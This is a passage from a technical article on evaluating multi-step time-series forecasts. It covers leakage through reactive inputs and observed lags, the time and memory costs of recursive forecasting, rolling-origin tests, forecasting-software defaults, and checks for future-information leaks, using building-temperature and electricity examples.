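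The running example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the supplier has a standby generator, and operators raise its output by half of any rise in demand, with some variation of their own:

z(t) = 0.5 y(t) + n(t), where n has variance 1.

The best forecasts from the weather alone have an error variance of 5.26. If the analyst adds the generator's recorded output z(t) as another "exogenous" input, the error variance falls to 2.27 and R² rises from 0.50 to 0.78. The forecasts improve because z(t) reveals part of each hour's shock, which nobody could have known at midnight. It adds no information about the weather. If the operators responded an hour late, the column would contain a noisy copy of lag 1.

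A simple question identifies such inputs. Would the input have had the same value if the target had turned out differently after the forecast origin? The last four words matter, because a manager may set next week's price in response to last month's sales. That price reacts to the target's past, which the forecaster also knows, so it is a legitimate input. For room temperatures, the answers are:

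| Input | Same value if the room had been warmer? | Known at the origin? |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the week | Yes | Yes |
| Outdoor temperature | Yes | Only as a forecast |
| Thermostat setting on a fixed schedule | Yes | Yes |
| Thermostat setting that occupants adjust | No | No |
| Recorded airflow | No | No |

An input's recorded values are valid for both ex post and ex ante scores only if the input does not react to the target and is known in advance. Outdoor temperature does not react to the room, so its recorded values give a valid ex post score, but an ex ante score needs the temperature forecast available at the time.

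A column's name can wrongly suggest that its values are known in advance. The sensors in Sun and colleagues' data include a "supply air flow rate set point", but in many buildings the box calculates this number from the gap between the room's temperature and its setting, so it depends on the target as much as the airflow does.

Statistical checks can help when the analyst does not know how an input arises. Meese and Rogoff cite evidence that their inputs respond to exchange rates. It comes from models in which every variable depends on the past values of all the others. Similarly, an analyst can check whether past room temperatures help predict the airflow. Knowing how the equipment works is more reliable, because this check may miss a reaction within a single time step, and it may give a false positive when something else, such as the morning sun, drives both series.

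A model can also learn the wrong physics when its inputs react to the variable it forecasts. More cool air lowers a room's temperature, but in the records, airflow is high when rooms are warm, so a model may learn that cooling heats the room. In *The Smart Buildings Control Suite*, Goldfeder, Dean and colleagues (2024) point out that accurate predictions don't guarantee correct responses, and they check for this error in a neural network model of a building. They vary the heating or cooling power from −4 to 4 kW at each time step and count a violation whenever extra cooling raises the predicted temperature. They also constrain the network's parameters so that its response has the right sign.

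Recorded reactions to the target are legitimate inputs for some tasks, such as estimating the temperature of a room whose sensor has failed. They are also used to test simulators. Goldfeder and colleagues start their building simulator from a recorded state, replay the recorded heating and cooling policy for a day or two, and compare the simulated temperatures with the real ones. This is an ex post test of how the simulated building responds to given settings. If the real policy responded to cold rooms, though, the replayed settings may contain some information about the real temperatures.

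### Contests that withhold the target

Contest organizers can prevent entrants from using observed lags by withholding the target's values or barring their use. The UrbanAI 2025 contest on room temperatures barred entrants from using any temperatures recorded during the validation period. The task used real building data, according to UrbanAI's *Workshop Contest*.

A ban on using the temperatures does not by itself prohibit using airflow readings. The data that Sun and colleagues used from the same building include the airflow for every zone, and in *XGBoost with physics-informed features and residual regressor for the SBCS benchmark*, Pyltsov describes the benchmark as having "a large exogenous matrix". An entrant who used airflow recorded during the validation months could have followed the rule on temperatures and still obtained much of the information that the rule was meant to withhold.

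The weather and thermostat settings in Gokhman's published entry are a safer choice. The weather came from records, so the score is ex post. The paper compares three linear models (Linear, NLinear and DLinear) with three Transformer models. NLinear did best, with a test error of 0.246 in normalized units, which can't be converted to degrees without the scaling factor.

The paper's results are hard to interpret. Two of the six models have identical test results, which is very unlikely for different designs and suggests a copying mistake or a repeated run. The main text describes forecasts from exogenous data, but one version of the abstract describes a "univariate setting" that uses only past indoor temperatures. That version also ranks DLinear first, while the abstract on the workshop's site ranks NLinear first.

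If the models used only weather and settings, the 0.246 is the error of a simulation that could run for months. If they also used past indoor temperatures, it is the error of 96-step forecasts, each starting from recent readings that the contest did not allow. NLinear's design adds to the doubt about which inputs were used. In its usual form, it subtracts the last value of its input window and adds it back to the forecast, which makes most sense when the input is the target's own history.

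The published entry also did not win. NeurIPS lists Rocco Giudice of the Politecnico di Torino as the winner (*Smart Buildings Contest Winner*, 2025) and Shundong Li of Worcester Polytechnic Institute as the runner-up (*Smart Buildings Contest Runner Up*, 2025). A later contest, described in *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (Goldfeder, Rai and colleagues, 2026), scores control policies in simulated buildings instead of temperature forecasts.

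An electricity contest in 2025 had a similar rule. Entrants received two years of hourly loads from the Californian utility PG&E, with temperature and sunlight at five sites, and had to forecast a third year of loads, which the organizers withheld. Roy, Pyltsov and Hu (2025), in *IISE PG&E Energy Analytics Challenge 2025*, explain that the missing loads ruled out autoregressive terms. They also decided against using predicted loads as lags, because the errors would accumulate.

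The contest also let a forecast for a given day use all of that day's temperature and sunlight figures, but none from later days. The 1 a.m. forecast could therefore use the same day's 11 p.m. temperature. Roy and colleagues do not say whether these figures were forecasts or measurements. If they were measurements, the contest's scores were ex post.

Roy and colleagues trained a separate model for each hour of the day, with weather, month, weekend and holiday as inputs. Because the test loads were secret, they measured accuracy by training on one known year and predicting the other. The table gives average percentage errors for five of their twelve models.

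| Model | Train on year 1, predict year 2 | Train on year 2, predict year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Random forest | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| LSTM | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Transformer | 8.3 | 8.9 |
| TimeGPT (a pretrained forecasting model) | 14.3 | 14.8 |

XGBoost explained about 85% of the variance in hourly load without lagged load. It may not beat the networks in ordinary forecasting, where past loads are available and networks often use them well. Two years is also a short record for training large networks.

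Adding earlier weather made little difference. With one lagged value of the weather inputs, the XGBoost model's typical error rose from 161.1 to 162.9 in the first test and from 178.9 to 180.3 in the second, but fell from 264.5 to 258.5 in cross-validation. Roy and colleagues suggest that people in their data respond mainly to the current temperature, whereas in the running example past weather matters a great deal because its effect on demand fades slowly.

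Organizers can also run a contest ex ante. Polytechnic of Porto (2025) ran a 2025 contest on forecasting electricity use in a smart building. Entrants submitted forecasts day by day, and each day the organizers released forecast temperatures and the previous day's actual consumption. Entrants could use observed lags from the day before, which a working forecaster would also have, and errors in the weather forecast affected their scores.

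## What do recursive and precomputed lags cost in time and memory?

A forecast of room temperatures over several months, like the one in the UrbanAI contest, can have tens of thousands of steps. An analyst can precompute the short lags for such a forecast or generate them recursively, and the two methods take very different amounts of computing time.

### Counting the work

The validation period that Saha and Shinde used is a convenient example. It has 123 building zones and 53,292 time steps, apparently of five minutes each, which makes about 185 days. With one row per zone and step, the test table has

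123 × 53,292 = 6,554,916 rows.

Suppose the model uses ten lag columns of past temperatures and rolling means. In double precision each number takes 8 bytes, so the columns take 0.52 GB. Once they are filled, a single call to the model (one run on a batch of rows) can forecast the whole period, because no forecast depends on another. Exogenous-only predicted lags need two calls, one for each model.

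A recursive free run needs far less memory than precomputed lags. If the longest lag is six hours, the program keeps the last 72 temperatures for each of the 123 zones and overwrites the oldest one at every step. That takes 123 × 72 × 8 bytes, or about 71 KB. But if the model uses lag 1, the forecast for 10:05 depends on the forecast for 10:00, so the program must make 53,292 model calls one after another, each for 123 rows.

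Memory rarely decides the matter at this size. An ordinary laptop can hold 0.52 GB, and a program can also build the columns in batches from the single temperature series, which takes 52 MB. Time matters more, and a simple formula describes it:

time = calls × F + rows × c,

where F is the fixed cost of a call and c is the cost of computing one row. The table assumes that F is 1 millisecond. It gives times for an ordinary processor, with c at 1 microsecond, and for hardware that computes many rows at once, with c at 0.01 microseconds. These values are illustrative.

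| Lags | Calls in sequence | Lag storage | Time, ordinary processor | Time, parallel hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 1 | 0.52 GB | 6.6 s | 0.07 s |
| Exogenous-only predicted | 2 | 0.52 GB | 13.1 s | 0.13 s |
| Recursive, one step per call | 53,292 | 71 KB | 59.8 s | 53.4 s |
| Recursive, 12 steps per call | 4,441 | 71 KB | 11.0 s | 4.5 s |

Parallel hardware makes the precomputed methods a hundred times faster but barely speeds up one-step recursion, which spends most of its time on the fixed overhead of its calls. The last row shows an easy way to save time. Saha and Shinde use lags of one, three and six hours, so the newest lag is 12 steps old. If no other input uses more recent temperatures, the program can forecast 12 steps in each call and get exactly the same result.

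In practice, a large part of the time each call takes is fixed, regardless of forecast length. *Time Series Foundation Models on the Edge* (Pichler, Podest and colleagues, 2026) timed nine versions of pretrained forecasting networks on short inputs. Some had to produce two or four times their usual output to reach 64 steps, yet eight of the nine took at most 1.35 times as long as for their smallest forecast. One network, TiRex-2, took 14 milliseconds per call on a server's graphics processor and about 120 on a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer. At those speeds, 53,292 calls would take 12 minutes on the server and 1.8 hours on the Raspberry Pi. TiRex-2 works in blocks of 32 steps, which would reduce the number of calls to 1,666 and the times to 23 seconds and just over three minutes.

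### Many series, long windows and many origins

Recursion adds little time when there are many short series. A shop that forecasts 100,000 products for 28 days needs 28 calls of 100,000 rows each. On the ordinary processor, the fixed overhead of those calls adds 0.03 seconds to the 2.8 seconds of computing. But for a single series of 53,292 steps, recursion takes almost 1,000 times as long as one pass.

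Long rolling windows reduce recursion's memory advantage. A one-week mean of five-minute readings covers 2,016 values, so the program must keep 2 MB for the 123 zones instead of 71 KB. A one-year window takes 103 MB. If the program sums the whole one-week window at every step, it performs 13 billion additions over the period. It can avoid almost all of them by keeping a running total, adding the newest value and subtracting the one that leaves the window.

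Neural networks that read a long history have a similar problem. Pichler and colleagues compared three ways of updating a forecast when new readings arrive. Some networks must process the entire history again. Others store intermediate results for each past block, which makes updates much faster, but time and memory still grow with the history. Recurrent networks such as TiRex-2 summarize the past in a state of fixed size. On histories of up to a million steps, TiRex-2's update time stayed constant, while all the networks that stored results for each block ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics processor when they handled 64 series at once. The paper shares authors with TiRex-2, but the difference in growth follows from the designs. A long history may not be worth the extra time and memory, since none of the nine networks became more accurate on average when given more history than in training.

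Testing from many forecast origins makes recursion easier to run in parallel, because forecasts from different origins don't depend on each other. To test day-ahead forecasts in the building, the analyst can start one at the beginning of each of the 185 days and advance them all together. This takes 288 calls of 22,755 rows each and 13 MB of storage. Starting a forecast every five minutes still takes 288 calls in sequence, but the total number of rows rises to about 1.9 billion. The ordinary processor would need over half an hour, and running all the origins at once would take 3.8 GB for the lags alone.

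When lags are predicted only from exogenous inputs and those inputs are recorded values, the program can reuse one table of predicted lags for every forecast origin. Archived weather forecasts would differ between origins, so the program would have to recompute the table for each one.

A network can't always reuse stored results from one forecast origin at the next. Many networks read their input in patches, which are blocks of consecutive values. *Why Do Time Series Models Need Long Context Windows?* (2026) points out that moving the window forward by one step changes the contents of every patch, so the network can't reuse earlier results. Pichler and colleagues moved the window forward by whole patches, which avoids the problem but restricts the choice of origins.

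### Why the leaking shortcut is tempting

The code that builds the training table also fills in observed lags for the test period, so using them needs no extra programming. They also cut the time to compare 200 settings by a free run on the ordinary processor from 3.3 hours with recursion to 22 minutes.

For most tests, though, saving time is a weak reason to use observed lags. The 185 day-ahead forecasts take 6.8 seconds, compared with 6.6 seconds for a single pass over observed lags. Observed lags save much time only in a single long run, where they are also most misleading.

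### Filling the lag column by repeated passes

The repeated shifting of predicted lags, mentioned earlier, is a method between the two extremes. The full procedure is:

1. Fill the lag column with a first guess, such as exogenous-only predictions, but use recorded values wherever they are on file at the origin.
2. Forecast every row at once.
3. Shift the forecasts down into the lag column, again keeping the recorded values.
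4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the forecasts stop changing.

Mathematicians call this Jacobi iteration. Song, Meng and colleagues (2020) prove in *Accelerating Feedforward Computation via Parallel Nonlinear Equation Solving* that it gives the recursive result after at most as many passes as there are steps, whatever the first guess. In a model with lag 1, the first row uses a recorded value, so its forecast matches the recursive one after one pass. The second row then receives the correct lag and matches after two passes. After m passes, the first m steps match the recursive forecast.

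For example, in the three-hour case used earlier, the midnight reading is 2, the hourly values of x are 1, 0 and 0.5, and the first guess for each hour is that hour's x.

| Pass | 1 a.m. | 2 a.m. | 3 a.m. |
|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.80 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.80 | 2.52 | 1.31 |
| 3 | 2.80 | 2.52 | 2.77 |

The later rows also improve before they become exact. If G is the gap between the current forecast and the recursive one, the running example's equation gives

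G(t) after m passes = 0.9^m × G(t−m) in the first guess.

Each pass multiplies the gap by 0.9, so 22 passes remove 90% of it and 44 remove 99%. The mean squared error converges faster because it depends on the square of the gap. In a long free run with this first guess, it is 9.53 before the first pass, 5.78 after ten and 5.30 after 22, compared with 5.26 for full recursion.

For the building, 22 passes would take about 1.5 seconds on the parallel hardware, compared with 53 seconds for one-step recursion. On the ordinary processor, they would take 144 seconds, more than twice as long as recursion, because every pass recomputes all 6.55 million rows.

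The number of passes needed depends on the series' memory and the age of the newest lag. Removing 90% of the gap takes two passes with a memory coefficient of 0.3 and 230 with a coefficient of 0.99. If the building's temperatures kept 0.9 of a departure after an hour, the same reduction would take 22 passes for a model whose newest lag was an hour old and 263 for one whose newest lag was five minutes old. For a random walk, each pass makes the forecast exact for one more step but doesn't shrink the gap at later steps.

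Song and colleagues stop when two successive passes differ by less than a tolerance. If the gap to the recursive forecasts is about the same size along the whole series, each pass in the running example removes a tenth of it, so the remaining gap is nine times the last change. An analyst who wants forecasts within 0.1 of the recursive ones should therefore continue until the change is about 0.01.

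In Song and colleagues' experiments, repeated passes generated images 25 and 26 times as fast as step-by-step computation with one network, and 2.1 and 6.5 times as fast with another. They describe a chain, in which each value depends only on the one before, as the least favorable structure. A model with only lag 1 is such a chain, so repeated passes speed it up only if a small remaining gap is acceptable.

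A linear model can be computed faster, and still exactly, by combining steps in pairs. In the running example, two hourly steps combine into one two-hour step with a weight of 0.81, two of those combine into a four-hour step, and so on. With enough processors, the time this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps (Gonzalez, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025, *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems*), so 53,292 steps need about 16 rounds of combining. Nonlinear models can use the same method by repeatedly replacing the model with a linear approximation. *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models* (Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues, 2025) shows that this works well when small disturbances fade over time. In chaotic systems, where disturbances grow, it converges too slowly to be useful.

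### Refining a forecast once

*Back to the Future* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) also feeds a first forecast back as an input, but trains new models to use it. A simple linear network first forecasts the whole horizon in one call. The method then cuts this forecast into overlapping segments, each a third of the horizon long, and attaches one segment to the recorded history for each of several second-stage models. These models predict the true future independently, and the final forecast averages the best of them. Because they learn from true values, they can correct the first forecast's mistakes, whereas repeated passes only approach the recursive forecast.

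Kim and Yoon report an error up to 58% lower, but that figure comes from a model with a high initial error. On 24-step forecasts of influenza-like illness, refinement cut a linear model's mean squared error from 1.62 to 0.67. DLinear, a slightly different linear model, had an error of 0.70 before refinement, which lowered it by only 6% to 8%. On exchange rates 720 steps ahead, DLinear's error fell by about 30%. On ETTm2, the electricity transformer series on which the first models were already well fitted, refinement made forecasts about 2% worse on average. The second stage takes about 8.3 times as long to train as the first model. Kim and Yoon don't report forecasting times. Forecasting needs two rounds of calls, with the second-stage models running in parallel.

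### Producing more steps per call

A recursive forecaster can also reduce its calls by producing more steps in each one. If a network predicts patches of P steps and returns K patches per call, a horizon of H steps takes H/(KP) calls, rounded up. The add-ons that Li and colleagues trained to imitate a frozen recursive network allow K to vary. For 720-step forecasts on four datasets, they report:

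| Patches per call | Average calls | Mean squared error | Time per forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.25 | 0.3402 | 23.19 ms |
| 2 | 7.75 | 0.3405 | 12.89 ms |
| 4 | 4.00 | 0.3400 | 6.93 ms |
| 8 | 2.00 | 0.3401 | 4.03 ms |

The forecasts were almost equally accurate at every width, and the widest version ran 5.54 times as fast as the original network. Li and colleagues timed the forecasts one by one, and they warn that the speedup may shrink when a graphics processor handles many at once. Their warning agrees with the formula for running time, since larger batches spread the fixed time over more rows.

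*Accelerating Time Series Foundation Models with Speculative Decoding*, by Subbaraman, Sun and colleagues (2025), combines wider output with the idea of checking a guess. A small, cheap network proposes several patches, and the large network checks them all in one call. The program keeps the proposals up to the first one that differs too much from the large network's own forecast, and replaces that one. If each proposal has a probability α of passing, a round with K proposals yields on average

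(1 − α^(K+1)) / (1 − α) patches.

With four proposals, this gives 4.1 patches per round at α = 0.9 and 1.9 at α = 0.5. If a call to the small network takes a quarter as long as a call to the large one, each round takes as long as two large calls. This doubles the speed in the first case and saves no time in the second. Subbaraman and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to 3.0 times, with accuracy between that of the small and large networks.

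For some networks, the fewest calls also give the best forecasts. *Dynamic Multi-Step Decoding for Time-Series Foundation Models* (Kim, Lee and Song, 2026) found that no fixed recursive schedule beat a single call for Chronos-2, a pretrained network, and that predicting one patch at a time was significantly worse. Choosing a schedule for each forecast reduced the error by 0.68% on the 19 tasks with the longest horizons, but took about 104 times as long. The best patch length can depend on the horizon. *Investigating the effects of the patch size in Time Series Foundation Models* (Yehya, Pantea and Dieuleveut, 2026) found that networks of the type that usually forecasts patch by patch did best with medium-sized patches overall and with longer patches at longer horizons.

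### Training through a rollout

Training a network on rollouts, which prepares it to use its own forecasts as inputs, takes more memory than running it. Back-propagation, the usual training method, works backwards through the computation and so needs the intermediate results of every step. A program that only forecasts can discard them as it goes.

Suppose a network for the building produces 10,000 intermediate numbers per row in single precision, at 4 bytes each. Training on all 123 zones then stores 4.9 MB for a one-step forecast, 1.4 GB for a one-day rollout of 288 steps and 262 GB for the whole period. Storing only the lags at every 17th step and recomputing the steps in between as needed reduces the memory for a one-day rollout to about 85 MB, but adds roughly one extra forward run.

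An analyst can also keep memory constant by using fewer sequences when the rollouts are longer. Forgione and Piga did this with 4,000 simulated samples from an electrical circuit, taking 62 stretches of 64 steps in each training iteration. This amounts to about as many rows as one-step training on the full record, which can process all of them in parallel. Their timings on a laptop were:

| Training method | Steps in sequence | Iterations | Total time | Time per iteration |
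|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 1 | 40,000 | 114 s | 2.9 ms |
| 64-step rollouts | 64 | 15,000 | 182 s | 12 ms |
| Simulation of the full record | 4,000 | 10,000 | about 2 hours | about 720 ms |

The one-step time comes from a run on noise-free data, and the other two come from runs with measurement noise. All three methods compute about 4,000 rows per iteration, so the time per iteration depends mainly on how many steps must run in sequence. Simulating the full record took about 60 times as long per iteration as the 64-step rollouts, close to the ratio of their lengths, and the resulting model was no more accurate.

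## How should a held-out test be run, and how can a reader check one?

A held-out test should match how the forecaster will use the model, so the analyst should repeat the electricity supplier's 24-hour forecast from every midnight in the test year. Forecasters call this rolling-origin evaluation because the forecast origin moves forward through the record. Hewamalage and colleagues contrast it with fixed-origin evaluation, which has only one origin.

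### Copying the working schedule

The analyst first lists the hour at which the supplier issues the forecast, the horizon, the delay before readings arrive, how often the supplier refits the model, and where it gets future inputs such as temperatures. The analyst then does the following for each origin:

1. Cut the demand file after the last reading that had arrived, and compute all lags and rolling features from what remains.
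2. Refit the model if the supplier would have refitted it that day.
3. Load the other inputs as they stood at that moment, such as the weather forecast issued that evening.
4. Forecast all 24 hours, and save each forecast with its origin and horizon.

Only after saving all the forecasts does the analyst add recorded demand to the table and compute errors.

The delay in step 1 is easy to forget. If readings arrive two hours late, the average error variance in the running example rises from 4.33 to 4.65. *Introduction to forecasting*, a guide to the Python library skforecast, describes a longer gap, where a user has to forecast all 24 hours of tomorrow at 11 a.m. today. The model therefore forecasts 36 hours, and the test scores only the last 24. In the running example, this schedule gives an average error variance of 5.19 and an R² of 0.51, compared with an R² of 0.59 for a forecast issued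 at midnight.

Refitting at every origin can be slow. In the guide's example, it increased the run time from 1.4 to 69.1 seconds and lowered the error by 1.6%. Skipping the refits causes no leak, because a model fitted once can still start each forecast from the latest readings.

### Errors by horizon, next to simple forecasts

An average over all 24 hours hides how the error grows, so the analyst should also compute it separately for each horizon:

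MSE(h) = [E₁(h)² + E₂(h)² + … + E_M(h)²] / M,

where E_m(h) is the error h steps after origin m, and M is the number of origins.

The same table needs simple forecasts made from the same origins. The last-value forecast repeats the newest reading for all 24 hours, and the seasonal forecast repeats the same hour of the previous day. Hewamalage and colleagues criticize papers that judge long forecasts of seasonal series only against non-seasonal methods. In the running example, the error variances are:

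| Forecast | Step 1 | Step 6 | Step 12 | Step 24 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model, recursive lags | 1.00 | 3.78 | 4.84 | 5.23 | 4.33 |
| Correct model, observed lags | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last value | 2.11 | 9.86 | 15.11 | 19.37 | 13.79 |
| Same hour yesterday | 19.37 | 19.37 | 19.37 | 19.37 | 19.37 |
| Long-run mean | 10.53 | 10.53 | 10.53 | 10.53 | 10.53 |

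The last value beats the long-run mean for the first six hours and loses to it afterwards, so a model needs to beat both. The seasonal forecast does badly here only because the running example has no daily cycle.

Published errors are often already divided by the error of a simple forecast. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, use the mean absolute scaled error:

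MASE = average |y − ŷ| / average |y(t) − y(t−m)|,

where m is the length of the season and the lower average comes from the history before the forecast. The result depends heavily on m. If the shocks are normally distributed, the best possible day-ahead forecast in the running example has a MASE of 0.47 with m = 24 and 1.42 with m = 1. A MASE above 1 therefore doesn't show that a long forecast is useless, because with m = 1 the lower average is the typical change in a single hour.

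### How many origins?

One origin gives only one error for each horizon, which is far too few to estimate the MSE. In the running example, errors made 24 hours ahead from different midnights are independent. If the shocks are normal, the standard error of the MSE at that horizon is about 26% of the MSE with a month of origins and about 7% with a year.

An example in the documentation of scalecast, a Python forecasting library, shows how much the choice of origin can matter. Four versions of one tree-based model forecast monthly sunspot numbers, first over a single test of 326 months and then over five tests of 120 months from different origins. The table gives the typical errors.

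| Settings of the model | One 326-month test | Average of five 120-month tests |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 24.5 | 49.8 |
| Tuned by cross-validation | 25.6 | 37.6 |
| Tuned by rolling cross-validation | 34.2 | 34.9 |
| Tuned on one validation period | 50.8 | 49.9 |

The default model is the best of the four in the single test and almost the worst in the five-origin test, where its error ranged from 29.8 to 88.6 across origins. The two tests also differ in horizon, and the five-origin test repeats the tuning at each origin. These differences may explain part of the change in ranking.

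Shchur and colleagues use up to 20 origins for datasets with fewer than ten series, up to ten for datasets with 10 to 2,000 series, and one for larger datasets. Many series can partly make up for few origins, but not if the same shocks affect them all, as when 2,000 shops are tested over the same holiday week.

Origins closer together than the horizon give several forecasts for the same hour, while origins further apart leave some hours without a forecast, as explained in spotforecast2_safe's *backtesting.validation.backtesting_forecaster*, a page on a similar Python package. Midnight origins match the supplier's schedule, but the five-hour forecast is always for 5 a.m. If demand is easy to predict at night, errors at short horizons may look small for that reason alone. To plot error against horizon, the analyst can run an extra test with origins 25 hours apart, so that the starting hour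 moves through all 24 hours of the day.

### Choosing the model before the test

The analyst should finish choosing a model before computing any test score. *4Cast Lab* includes a simulation in which an analyst instead tries ten models on the test set and reports the best one. The target is a random walk, so no model can truly beat a forecast that repeats the last value. The analyst still wrongly declares success in 32% of the simulated datasets and finds a high R² in more than 90%. The application itself chooses the model by cross-validation within the training period, tests it once against the stronger of two simple forecasts, and corrects for the number of models tried. This reduces false successes to between 0% and 1%, but it also makes real improvements harder to detect.

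Choosing the input columns can cause the same problem. Gogas, the application's developer, made 80 rows of data with 120 columns of noise and selected columns once, using all the training rows. Cross-validation then gave a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Repeating the selection inside each fold gave 0.42.

### What forecasting packages do by default

Forecasting software often offers one-step and multi-step tests through similar commands, and the default differs from package to package.

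The skforecast library has separate classes for multi-step and one-step tests, according to its guide *Hyperparameter tuning and lags selection*. TimeSeriesFold tests forecasts over the chosen horizon from successive origins. OneStepAheadFold tests only the next step, which is faster. The guide recommends a multi-step test of the final model even when the analyst has used one-step scores to choose the settings.

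The guide also claims that the two tests tend to select similar settings, but the studies of robots and cars described earlier give reason to doubt this. In the guide's own example, on 60 months of Australian spending on corticosteroid drugs, the two tests selected different settings. One model that appears in both lists of results had a mean absolute error of 0.172 over 12-month forecasts and 0.181 one month ahead, so a one-step score is not always lower. That model used five monthly lags, which probably can't follow a yearly cycle well at either horizon.

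Scalecast uses recursive lags for its tests by default but observed lags for tuning. In its sunspot example, the default model's typical error over the 326 test months was 24.5 with recursive lags and 18.7 with observed lags. The documentation describes the second figure as an average of 326 one-step forecasts and says that reporting it as accuracy over the whole period is misleading.

statsmodels, a Python library for statistics, makes one-step predictions unless the user sets the option "dynamic". From the point that the user gives, forecasts replace recorded values as lags. A whole number counts from the start of the prediction period, while a date is absolute. Another option, "information_set", needs more care. Its default uses data up to the previous period, but "filtered" also uses the value being predicted, and "smoothed" uses the entire dataset, including later values. Neither gives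 a valid forecast score.

Similarly, Stata, a commercial statistics program, uses recorded lags throughout its forecasts unless the user adds dynamic() with a starting date, according to the *arima postestimation* chapter of its manual. The chapter's example fits a model of US consumption to data up to the first quarter of 1978 and forecasts until the end of 1981. The one-step forecasts stay close to recorded consumption, while the errors of the dynamic forecasts grow over time. Both use the recorded money supply as an input, so even the dynamic forecasts are ex post.

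A user who builds the lag column by hand doesn't have this option. In a mailing-list exchange archived by Stata (2003), a user had fitted an ordinary regression on lagged values and wanted recursive forecasts, but the prediction command kept using the recorded lag column. A respondent suggested fitting the same regression with the arima command, whose predictions take time into account.

In the R package modeltime, wrapping a model in `recursive()` makes it forecast recursively. In the 24-step example of *Autoregressive Forecasting (Recursive Ensembles)*, the user gives the function the last 24 training rows and a rule for recomputing the lags. In a live forecast, the user can see from the missing short lags that an ordinary model won't work. In a held-out test, those lags are missing only if the analyst blanks the target in the test rows before computing any lags.

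Nixtla's mlforecast library forecasts recursively when a lag is shorter than the horizon. Nixtla's *Supercharge Your Sales Forecasts* holds back the last seven days of 15 grocery sales series and calls `predict(h=7)` on a model whose only input is lag 1. The forecasts become almost flat after the first day, whereas with observed lags they would have followed the weekly peaks a day late. The average error was 694 with lag 1 alone and 385 after adding calendar features and store details.

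A third version of the model, which added promotions and oil prices, had an error of 538. The tutorial gives this version the recorded oil prices for the test week. A shop forecasting on the first day would not have had them, so this score is partly ex post. The tutorial also tests from only one origin and does not compare the model with a last-value or seasonal forecast. Nixtla's automatic tuning tool can use several test windows, each as long as the horizon.

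| Software | To get a one-step score | To get a multi-step score |
|---|---|---|
| skforecast | OneStepAheadFold | TimeSeriesFold, with "steps" equal to the horizon |
| scalecast | dynamic_testing=False | Default for tests; dynamic_tuning=True for tuning |
| statsmodels (ARIMA) | Default | "dynamic" set to the first forecast period |
| Stata, after arima | Default | dynamic() with the first forecast period |
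| Stata, after regress | Default | Fit the model with arima instead |
| modeltime | Ordinary model on a full lag table | Model wrapped in recursive() |
| mlforecast | predict(h=1) from each new origin | predict(h=H) from each origin |

No setting in the table prevents leakage from columns that the analyst built beforehand. If the analyst computes a three-hour average of demand and passes it to the software as an exogenous input, the software treats the column as known in advance and uses the recorded averages, even in a multi-step test.

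### Overwriting the future

An analyst who has the code and data can check directly whether any forecast depends on later values of the target:

1. Choose an origin, run the whole program from the raw file, and save the forecasts.
2. In a copy of the raw file, replace every target value that would not have arrived by the origin with random numbers far outside the usual range.
3. Run the program again with the same random seed and compare the two sets of forecasts.

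If changing the readings after the forecast origin changes any forecast by more than a rounding error, future information has leaked into that forecast. In the running example with observed lags, adding 100 to the 4 a.m. reading raises the 5 a.m. forecast by 90. With lags computed recursively from midnight, the forecast stays the same.

The overwriting has to happen before the program computes any features, and the program should also refit the model. The check then covers leaks in the training rows, including rows whose targets fall after the origin, and leaks through quantities computed once for the whole file. temporalcv's *Why Time Series Is Different* gives the example of a "high volatility" label for returns above the 90th percentile of the full series. Later returns affect the percentile, so overwriting them changes earlier labels. The corrected version computes the percentile from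 earlier returns only.

A program can pass this check and still leak. Decision trees respond only when a value crosses one of their thresholds, so the analyst should repeat it with very high and very low numbers. Overwriting demand also leaves other columns unchanged. In the earlier example, the standby generator's recorded output would still carry information about the original demand, because its operators respond to demand. The analyst can also overwrite such columns after the origin, leaving only calendars, plans and forecasts that were on file at the time. This second test shows which forecasts rely on readings that the supplier would not have had.

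### Checks without the code

Readers of a published result usually have only the text, a few scores and perhaps a plot, but these can still reveal a problem.

The most useful check is a plot of error against horizon. Recursive errors usually grow with the horizon, so a flat line at the one-step level suggests that the lags came from observed values instead of the model's own predictions. A flat line at a higher level is normal for a model that uses only lag 24 or only exogenous inputs. Even a flat line at the one-step level can be legitimate when the main disturbance is measurement error that is new at each step, as in the noisy-meter series.

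Training error is a useful guide to one-step error, because training rows normally contain observed lags. In the sunspot example, the typical training error was 18.8, the test error with observed lags was 18.7, and the recursive test error was 24.5. A long-range test error close to the training error is therefore worth checking, unless the model was trained directly on long horizons.

Readers can also compare the model with the last-value forecast, provided both use readings of the same age. If a paper omits this comparison but publishes its data, they can compute the forecast in a few lines of code. For a series close to a random walk, a large advantage over the last value at long horizons is suspicious.

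The length of the record can be informative too. A test can't cover more time than the record contains after the training period.

### Two papers on one building

Sun and colleagues forecast temperatures in the building from the UrbanAI 2025 contest and report a mean absolute error of 4.20 over two weeks, which they describe as about 4°F. For the same building, Saha and Shinde report 0.101°F over two weeks, about one fortieth as much.

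Sun and colleagues list the room's temperatures over the preceding weeks among their inputs and the temperatures of the following weeks as the output, which describes a forecast from a single origin. They call the method autoregressive but don't explain how the program fills the lags during the two-week forecast. The error is probably too large for the program to have used recently recorded temperatures, because a room rarely changes by 4°F from one hour to the next.

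The error is also large compared with that of a constant forecast. In the three rooms that Sun and colleagues plot, temperatures stay between 65°F and 75°F, so a constant forecast of 70°F would never be wrong by more than 5°F, and would be wrong by 2.5°F on average if temperatures were spread evenly over that range. This comparison is rough because the reported average may cover many other rooms, but the paper doesn't report the error of a simple forecast, which would settle whether the model is useful.

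Saha and Shinde report errors for tests of several lengths, all on 123 zones:

| Length of test | Mean absolute error (°F) |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.325 |
| 1 week | 0.169 |
| 2 weeks | 0.101 |
| 1 year | 2.080 |
| 2.5 years | 2.826 |

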